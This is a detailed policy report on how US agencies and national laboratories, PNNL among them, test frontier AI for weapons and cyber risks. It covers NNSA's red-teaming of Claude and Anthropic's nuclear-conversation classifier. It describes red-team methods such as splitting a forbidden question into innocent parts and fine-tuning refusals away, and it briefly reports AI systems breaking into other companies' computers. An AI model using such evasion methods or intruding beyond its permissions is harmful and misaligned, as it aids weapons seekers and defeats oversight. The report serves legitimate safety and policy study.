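# Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and US Government Testing of Frontier AI for National Security Risks

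## PNNL and the 2024 division of AI testing among US agencies

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in Richland, Washington, is one of the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE). Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, runs it under contract for DOE's Office of Science. In November 2024 PNNL joined the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that tests advanced AI models for national security risks. DOE listed PNNL and nine other laboratories as first members.

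Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The worry is that one could help someone make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or attack computer networks. Two 2024 documents divided the work of checking for these dangers among US agencies: an August agreement between DOE and the Commerce Department, and an October presidential memorandum known as NSM-25. Neither assigns a task to PNNL by name, so what the laboratory may do under them depends on its place within DOE.

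### The laboratory and its sponsors

PNNL traces its security work to the 1940s, when scientists at nearby Hanford produced the country's first plutonium for the Manhattan Project. For fiscal year 2026, it reported 1,234 scientists, engineers and professional staff in national security research and $826 million in funding for that research. Its researchers detect radioactive material, monitor for nuclear explosions and use nuclear forensics to work out where samples of nuclear material came from. They have a Radiochemical Processing Laboratory for handling such material and a Shallow Underground Laboratory. Other groups detect pathogens, explosives and contraband, or work on "threat-agnostic" biodefense, which aims to recognize a dangerous organism without knowing beforehand which one to look for.

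A different part of DOE is responsible for nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) describes NNSA as a semiautonomous agency within the department that maintains the weapons stockpile, works against the spread of nuclear weapons, responds to nuclear emergencies and supplies the Navy with reactors and fuel. PNNL does a great deal of work for NNSA but is not one of its three laboratories, which are Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia.

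The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $238.8 million for PNNL, not far below Livermore's $283.0 million. About half of PNNL's share is for securing radioactive sources and catching nuclear smugglers. NNSA's work on AI models falls under a different heading, counterterrorism and counterproliferation, where PNNL would receive $14.3 million, compared with $127.4 million for Livermore, $115.5 million for Los Alamos and $98.1 million for Sandia. That heading also pays for emergency response teams and forensics, so the figures do not measure spending on AI, but they suggest that most of NNSA's people who study nuclear threat devices work at the other three labs.

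### What the tests try to find out

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before release, while its developer can still change it or add safeguards. Testing after release also matters, because users discover new ways of using a model and developers update it. One testing method is red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. A nuclear engineer might pose as someone trying to build a bomb, split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, and judge whether the combined replies would help build one.

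The most important quantity in such work is uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could do without it. A model that repeats an encyclopedia article on fission provides little uplift, but one that finds and corrects an error in a novice's procedure may provide a lot, even if every fact in its reply is already published. To estimate uplift, testers need some idea of what people can achieve with books, search engines and their own training, as well as a score for the model's answers.

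Secrecy law complicates this kind of judgment for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is "restricted data", which only people with the right clearance may see. To decide whether a model has described a weapon component correctly, a grader must know the correct answer, which may be secret. A tester without clearance can tell that a model discusses nuclear physics fluently, but can't always check what it says about weapons. A list of good test questions would also show an outsider which details are important. If the model answers correctly, its output may itself be restricted data, so the computer that stores it must meet the rules for secret information.

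An AI system may also work out sensitive facts from pieces of information that are harmless on their own. In its 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy asks for money to study how AI tools, combined with openly available computer codes, could strengthen an adversary and undermine current standards for protecting information.

### The memorandum of understanding of August 2024

The first of the two documents is the Department of Energy's (DOE) *Memorandum of Understanding* with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, was the last to sign, on 22 August 2024. At the time, NIST housed the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The agreement treats NNSA as part of DOE, and NNSA's administrator, Jill Hruby, signed it alongside DOE's under secretary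 for science, Geraldine Richmond.

In its third clause, the two departments state their purpose, which is to evaluate AI models, write guidelines for evaluating them, and research ways to reduce their risks. This work covers both openly available and proprietary frontier models. The fourth clause includes DOE's national laboratories as a group.

The agreement's fifth clause assigns the testing. DOE will "lead" classified and unclassified evaluations for radiological and nuclear threats. It will "perform" classified and unclassified evaluations for chemical and biological threats, before and after deployment. Commerce will lead unclassified evaluations of effects on national security, public safety, the economy and society, with examples that include chemical and biological threats, cyberattack, autonomy and loss of control. Both departments may therefore test whether a model could help with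 a nerve agent. Commerce leads unclassified tests of this kind, but the agreement names no leader for classified ones.

Commerce also leads negotiations with AI companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments, so a DOE laboratory would usually get a company's unreleased model through Commerce. The tenth clause still allows each department to work with other organizations, as NNSA did when it tested Anthropic's Claude models.

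Laboratory staff take part "at the direction of DOE or NNSA" and within the terms of the contracts under which companies and universities operate the laboratories. Commerce is to deal with the laboratories through DOE's program offices, so a request for PNNL's chemists or nuclear scientists would ordinarily come through a DOE or NNSA office. Membership of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a separate body at NIST, requires a separate agreement.

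DOE also offers Commerce information about its computing facilities, including supercomputers and classified cloud systems, and promises its best effort to accommodate requests to use them. Commerce staff may learn the results of classified tests if they hold clearances and have a need to know. The two departments intend to exchange red-teaming techniques and results. They committed to announcing the agreement and maintaining a website about their joint activities, but not to publishing any test results.

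The agreement creates no legally binding obligations and transfers no money. Each department pays its own costs, so any testing at PNNL under the agreement would need separate funding, presumably from a DOE or NNSA program. The agreement runs for five years, until August 2029. The parties can end it earlier by mutual consent, and either can withdraw on 30 days' notice.

### NSM-25 and its deadlines

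Two months later, on 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden turned this loose arrangement into orders with the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Three parts of its section 3.3 divide the testing among agencies.

Section 3.3(c) made AISI the government's main contact with AI developers and directed Commerce to build a lasting capability to lead unclassified pre-deployment testing, but expressly left nuclear risk to DOE. Section 3.3(f) assigned classified testing for cyber risks to the National Security Agency (NSA) and for nuclear and radiological risks to DOE, "acting primarily through" NNSA. Section 3.3(g) covered classified chemical and biological testing, which the government had yet to organize. All of this testing was voluntary for developers.

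| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads, mainly through NNSA |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads; DOE also performs them | DOE performs them; NSM-25 adds a roadmap and a pilot project |
| Cyberattack | Commerce leads | NSA |
| Autonomy | Commerce leads | No agency named |

The White House set its deadlines in days from the signing. As calendar dates, the main ones were these:

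| Deadline | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | DOE, mainly through NNSA | Seek to develop a capability for rapid, systematic nuclear and radiological testing |
| 21 February 2025 | NSA | Develop a capability for classified testing of offensive cyber threats |
| 22 April 2025 | DOE | Use the nuclear capability for initial evaluations of a frontier model, finishing within 30 days of NNSA's receiving it |
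| 22 April 2025 | AISI | Pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before release |
| 22 May 2025 | DOE, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and AISI | Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations |
| 21 July 2025 | DOE | Establish a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 21 July 2025 | DOE | Send the President a first assessment of nuclear and radiological results |

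The White House specified in detail what DOE's nuclear testing capability should include. DOE was to have computers that could run classified and unclassified tests, using restricted data and secret information about threats. It was to create and regularly update automated evaluations, which give a model a fixed set of problems and score its replies with little human labor. It also had to build an interface through which human experts could red-team a model. Automated tests make it easy to compare models, while an expert can pursue an unexpected answer. Lastly, DOE needed technical and legal arrangements for moving models quickly and securely into its facilities, whether they came from the government, a company, or the public release of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.

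DOE was to test models without significant modification and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material. Fine-tuning matters because an unmodified commercial model usually refuses dangerous requests, which conceals what it knows. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one with open weights, can train the refusals away or add specialist knowledge. Developers now frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for Commerce's testing, according to Executive Gov, a trade publication.

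DOE had to report to the President every year, summarizing each evaluation of the past 12 months, recommending any corrective action, and stating whether the scientific tools behind the tests were adequate. Every agency that conducted or paid for safety tests had 30 days to share the results with AISI, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

The chemical and biological provisions were at an earlier stage. The roadmap had to settle the scope and priority of classified tests, the handling of sensitive information, and safeguards so that nobody would misconstrue the work as "offensive capability development". When a government laboratory tests whether a model can guide someone toward a biological weapon, other countries may see an attempt to make one, and the United States is party to treaties that forbid both chemical and biological weapons. DHS was to supply information on threats and help interpret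 results, and DOE's pilot project was to provide the experts, infrastructure and facilities.

In *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), a statement released the day after the signing, the Department of Energy described its role as leading nuclear and radiological testing through NNSA and coordinating across the government on chemical, biological and other threats. It did not mention individual laboratories.

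### Whether DOE met the deadlines

No known public document shows that DOE met any of them. If DOE wrote the reports to the President, they went through the national security adviser, and none has become public.

There is indirect evidence that the nuclear testing capability exists. DOE was already at work when the memorandum came out. In November 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) offered the department advice on its "ongoing" red-teaming and safety tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In June 2025, four months after the first deadline, the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) requested funds for NNSA to "maintain" a repeatable framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability, which implies that something was already in place. NNSA also wanted to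 retain experts for timely evaluations of the radiological and nuclear "knowledge, capabilities, and implications" of frontier models, a phrase that also appears in NSM-25.

The 2027 request repeats that aim and names the office responsible, Nuclear Threat Science, a program that the Department of Energy calls NNSA's lead for understanding how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. Its proposed budget rises from $148.0 million to $200.1 million, most of it for subjects other than AI. The program works with the weapons design laboratories and uses classified computing facilities. Five national laboratories, which the request does not name in that passage, support its technical work on materials, computer codes and experiments. This is good evidence of a continuing program, but it does not give the date of a first evaluation or the model tested.

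Less is publicly known about the chemical and biological pilot. The White House named no laboratory for it, and neither did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024). There is no known announcement of its opening or location. PNNL would be a natural candidate, given its work on pathogens and chemical threats, but other DOE laboratories also have relevant expertise. An August 2025 federal award notice, reposted by GovernmentContracts.us as *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), covers similar work. Its place of performance is Gaithersburg, Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters, so it appears to be part of Commerce's effort, and nothing in the notice connects it to DOE's pilot.

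### Which parts remain in force

President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25, along with "associated guidance", on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House justified the change in the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), by saying that the old memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. The last deadline in the table above had passed more than ten months before the rescission.

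The replacement memorandum's public text is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence use, and it does not require DOE to test models for nuclear, chemical or biological risk. It does give DOE a role in planning a test range for national security uses and in partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, which may include joint red-team exercises. The White House also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain a testing assignment like the earlier one. The rescission alone does not stop NNSA from testing, because the new memorandum leaves intact the authority that agencies hold by law.

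The agreement between DOE and Commerce is probably still in force. Its five-year term has not ended, and there is no known public notice that either side has withdrawn. It cites Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, but only as background; the departments signed under their own statutory powers. It also predates NSM-25 by two months, so it is hard to count as guidance associated with that memorandum. *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* (Bennet, 2026), a trade press article from August 2026, still describes the agreement partly in the present tense, which is weak evidence that it remains in force. The article covers a newer agreement between NIST and DOE's Office of Science, for a program to speed up scientific research with AI. NIST's announcement of the newer agreement did not mention testing models for dangers or replacing the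 2024 arrangement.

Helena Fu coordinated the agreement for DOE as director of its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies. That office has since become the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps, in a reorganization that the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described in November 2025. The reorganization left NNSA largely unchanged. The division between Commerce's unclassified tests and other agencies' classified ones has also become less clear. Under agreements that Commerce announced in May 2026, it will test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports.

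## PNNL on the TRAINS Taskforce, 2024 to 2026

NIST announced the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) on 20 November 2024, less than a month after NSM-25 had divided the testing among agencies. Experts on nuclear weapons, disease and computer attacks work in different parts of the government, but a single model may be relevant to all of them. PNNL has belonged to the taskforce from the start, though little is public about its work there.

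### The taskforce as announced

NIST's AI Safety Institute (AISI) was the first chair. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the agency named these founding members:

- DOE, with ten national laboratories
- the National Institutes of Health
- the Department of Defense, with the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Department of Homeland Security, with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)

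The Department of Energy (2024) published the same announcement with the laboratories' names: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. All three NNSA laboratories are on the list. PNNL is one of five members from DOE's Office of Science, along with Argonne, Brookhaven, Lawrence Berkeley and Oak Ridge.

The taskforce covers radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST ended this list with "and more" but did not mention autonomy or loss of control, which DOE and Commerce had included in their August 2024 agreement.

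Members were to work together to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks (standardized tests for comparing models), assess national security risks, and conduct red-teaming exercises. Each member was to contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. NIST did not say which member would work on which risk, and it announced no budget or schedule.

### PNNL's two representatives

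PNNL announced its membership in the TRAINS Taskforce on 27 December 2024 and named Jessica Baweja and Nathan Hodas as its representatives (PNNL, 2024). Baweja, an applied research psychologist, led the AI literacy subcommittee of the laboratory's Center for AI, which promotes good practice in the use of generative AI. Hodas led what PNNL calls its Generative AI Investment.

Baweja expected the taskforce to give AI safety experts a chance to evaluate models before release and help determine "what risks, if any," a model might present to the public and whether people could use it for harm. Hodas was more concerned with how quickly people adopt AI, often before anyone has established best practices or understood what a system can do. Hodas said the taskforce could explore the strengths and weaknesses of new models to help decide which safeguards the models needed.

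Both were describing work to come. Neither said that PNNL had tested a model, or mentioned nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Baweja, a psychologist, could help design a study of uplift, in which some volunteers attempt a task with a model and others attempt it without one. Such a study requires comparable participants and fair measures of performance, as well as knowledge of the science behind the task. Hodas could contribute knowledge of how generative models behave. Judging by their job titles, neither is a weapons specialist, but they could have brought in some of the many PNNL employees who study nuclear material, pathogens and explosives. Both appear again in PNNL's published work, Baweja in a report on nuclear security and Hodas at an "AI Jam" where laboratory scientists tried out companies' models.

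NIST's 2026 statements about the taskforce do not name individual laboratories, so they do not show whether PNNL still has a seat or whether Baweja and Hodas still fill it.

### From AISI to CAISSI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established AISI, the taskforce's chair, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 4 May 2026 NIST updated its original announcement to say that the taskforce had continued to expand under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies, but it did not list them. The founding members came from five departments, including Commerce, but some departments sent more than one agency, so it is unclear how much the group had grown.

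CAISI took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of a new era. By 30 September, NIST had put the new term in the title of its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017). The center was renamed at about the same time. The exact date is uncertain, but it was no later than 28 October, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* (2026) described the center as "recently renamed".

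The center also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Chris Fall then led the center for three months before resigning in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

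NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the center's current duties. The center leads unclassified evaluations of commercial systems, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples omit nuclear weapons, which fits the older arrangement under which DOE leads nuclear testing. The center also assesses foreign systems, including for possible backdoors. NIST names DOE among the agencies that help the center develop methods and conduct evaluations. The national laboratories could therefore take part through DOE, although the description does not mention the taskforce.

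### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and a spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes an arrangement in which CAISI evaluates models before and after public release and does related research with the companies. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

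The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. NIST did not say whose computers the testers would use. In the 2024 agreement, DOE had offered Commerce information about its classified computing systems, so DOE facilities are one possibility.

NIST gave the taskforce a supporting role. Evaluators from across government "may participate" in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A PNNL chemist could help test a Google model, or tell CAISI that a proposed question measures the wrong skill, without the laboratory running its own evaluation. NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations involved people from other agencies, or whether any of those people came from a national laboratory.

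The announcement soon went offline. On 11 May, visitors to its address got an error message, and later a redirect to CAISI's main website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Transformer notes that the Commerce Department gave no explanation. Removing the page did not in itself cancel the agreements.

### Limits on CAISI's public reports

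A month later, the administration restricted what CAISI could publish, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* on 9 June 2026, relying on unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the *Journal*'s account, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the *Journal* article as its source.

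The reason, according to the *Journal*, was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic's Mythos was one of the models that worried officials. Anthropic had first given Mythos only to selected companies and organizations so they could look for security vulnerabilities. It released a public version with additional safeguards that same week. A detailed report on such a model could help attackers by showing which dangerous tasks it does well.

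People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some administration officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on 30 June. He asked them to let CAISI publish research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also shared some of the government's concerns, namely that adversaries might steal AI technology,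 corrupt a model's training data, or feed a system hidden instructions. He wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together.

CAISI kept publishing some assessments. NIST's publications page includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August 2026. Both models have open weights that anyone can download and test, so assessing them does not depend on a confidential access agreement with a US company. The pause may have applied mainly to American models, but the instruction is not public.

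### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the new executive order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft would have given the NSA, the Treasury Department and other agencies 90 days to test new models for cybersecurity and national security concerns. CyberScoop, a trade publication, reported that Trump postponed that version in May, hours before the planned announcement of its signing.

The signed version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about hacking. Its third section sets up a classified benchmarking process to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days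 before they release it to other "trusted partners", which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers can also help the government choose those partners.

Several agencies have a part in this process:

| Agency or official | Part in testing under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | Develop the benchmarking process and design the voluntary framework |
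| NSA director | Makes the determination on covered frontier models |
| National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the CISA director | Advise the NSA director on that determination |
| Commerce, through NIST's director | Advises on the process and the framework |
| DOE | Not named; may take part among "other agencies, as appropriate" |

The order therefore assigns no role to DOE or its laboratories, and it does not mention CAISI or the TRAINS Taskforce. It assigns work to the NSA and CISA, which were founding members of the taskforce, but places that work under different leadership. Its benchmarking process does not cover nuclear, chemical or biological tests, so the order does not change DOE's nuclear work.

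Three days later, in NSPM-11, Trump did give DOE a role in securing data centers and advanced AI technology. That work could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the work is meant to protect AI systems, not to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Testing under the order is voluntary for companies, and Trump expressly ruled out using the section to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service points out that the process could miss important models if developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks. It also notes that the administration had taken a more forceful approach elsewhere by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The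 Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts whether CISA can do its share, since the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

### The August framework and the argument over secrecy

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the tests and the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalized the details. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

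The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, objects to the NSA director's role in this system. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues that the director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and that no expert outside the process could catch an error. Under the order, three departments do develop the benchmark together, and the director must consult other officials. But all of them work for the government, and the benchmark is classified.

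The government has reasons for keeping such tests secret. Attackers could learn from a published benchmark which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, and a developer who knew the threshold could work out how to stay just below it. Public questions may also end up in a model's training data, and a high score could then reflect memory more than skill.

Liu's proposal would leave most of this secrecy in place. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centers work mainly for a government sponsor, already have secure facilities, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this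 manageable because the centers already have contracts with the department. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

This is a reasonable answer to the secrecy argument, because an outside check does not have to be public. PNNL is also a federally funded research and development center, but DOE sponsors it, while Liu's examples all work for the Defense Department. A similar objection could apply to nuclear testing, where NSM-25 had DOE build the tests, run them and judge whether its own tools were adequate.

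### DualChem, a published benchmark

Some of the testing work still becomes public through CAISSI's partners. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI introduced DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. It was the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and the center had announced in February 2025. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

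DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts curated them, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are realistic and their purpose is ambiguous, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, gave the example of how to synthesize a protein, since a chemist could use the same process to make something useful or something harmful.

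Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' assessments of how serious a question's dual-use risk was often differed from those of experts. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

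The accuracy scores do not measure uplift, since a correct answer might be easy to find in a textbook or useless to someone without laboratory skills. CAISI is working on guidance for evaluating uplift, and NIST is accepting comments on a draft until 22 February 2027.

Scale sells testing services, so it has a commercial interest in government demand for more benchmarks. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests for any subject the government cared about. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them in advance, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality. There is no known evidence that PNNL or any other DOE laboratory helped build DualChem.

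## What has been published about national laboratories testing companies' models

Most of the public detail about this kind of testing comes from two projects. NNSA tested Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks, and Los Alamos National Laboratory studied whether OpenAI's ChatGPT could guide novices through a biology experiment. No source reports that PNNL took part in either project.

### NNSA's red-teaming of Claude

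NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, four months before DOE and Commerce signed their agreement on testing. Axios made the work public that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA wanted to know whether people could misuse the model, for example to develop nuclear weapons. A pilot program extended the tests to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

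The testers worked in a Top Secret cloud environment, which allows the use of classified information. Anthropic arranged this through its existing partnership with Amazon, and believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before.

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published how many experts took part in the red-teaming, what they asked, or what they found, including whether Claude ever told them something that would help a weapons program. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote only that NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming its models and that the evaluations were continuing.

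### How Anthropic and NNSA built the nuclear classifier

The same announcement introduced a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. This one separates concerning conversations about nuclear weapons from benign ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Both partners had information they could not share. NNSA's knowledge of weapons is classified, and Anthropic has to protect its users' conversations. They got around this in four steps:

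1. NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that checks conversations in real time.
3. Starting from example prompts supplied by NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic test prompts, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
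4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and the two repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes a test of Anthropic's classifier on more than 300 synthetic prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

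### What the accuracy figures imply

Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but the three percentages are enough to work it out. If *p* is the share of concerning prompts, the classifier was right on 94.8% of that share and on all of the rest:

0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962

This gives *p* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would be concerning and 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

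Zero errors on 81 benign prompts is a good result, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, with 95% confidence. This estimate comes from the statistical "rule of three," under which the upper bound is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an error (here, 3/81).

A false-positive rate of 3.7% would matter a great deal in use because concerning conversations are rare. In an invented example, users have 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects, of which 100 are concerning. The table compares two false-positive rates for this example, both consistent with the test results.

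| | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 3.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning conversations flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Benign conversations flagged | 100 | about 3,700 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 2.5% |

A reviewer would find a real problem in about half of flagged conversations at the lower rate, and in one in 40 at the higher rate. Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts with no errors to show that the rate was no higher than 0.1%.

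The calculation also assumes that the benign prompts resembled what real users write, but Anthropic acknowledges that its synthetic examples were clearer than actual traffic. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If the published scores come from prompts already used to adjust the classifier, they are probably too high. Anthropic called the results preliminary.

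### False alarms in real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier experimentally on some Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

Anthropic corrected these with a second tool, called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A single question about uranium enrichment may look suspicious, but a batch of similar questions about the same week's headlines looks like public interest in the news. With this context, the system identified the conversations as harmless.

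A second check of this kind makes a high false-positive rate more manageable, since people need to read only the flagged material it does not dismiss. It could also dismiss a real attempt that resembles discussion of the news. Anthropic gave no figures for the flags or the corrections, so outsiders cannot calculate how well the two tools work together.

The only evidence given that the classifier catches real threats is one incident, in which it flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some Anthropic red-teamers entered during routine tests without knowing it was running. This was a fairer test than the synthetic prompts because the red-teamers were not trying to test the classifier. But they were Anthropic employees, and someone building a weapon would have more reason to disguise a question.

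Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA.

### The "security theater" objection

Two months later, *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025), an article in *Wired*, asked whether Anthropic's plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon would work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and security theater. According to the summary on the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* page, the argument is that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

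In August, Anthropic justified the work partly by saying that models are becoming more capable and that it wants to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. It also said that a private company cannot easily judge this alone, because so much of the relevant information is secret.

A model can provide uplift without secret training data, for example by correcting a user's mistakes, though Khlaaf is right that a classifier cannot prevent a model from revealing information it doesn't have. The classifier also examines what the user is trying to do, so it could alert Anthropic to a would-be bomb maker even if Claude's answers were useless. How much protection it adds depends on how much Claude could help, and the best evidence on that is NNSA's unpublished red-teaming results.

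### NNSA and Anthropic in 2026

The partnership faced a political obstacle in late February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* attributes the order to a dispute over AI safety. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions and wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or to operate weapons without human involvement.

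Agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson said DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of it (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). DOE has not announced the outcome. There is no public confirmation that NNSA's tests continued, but they may have, since testing a model for dangers is different from using it for office work, and CAISI's testing partnership with Anthropic was still running in May.

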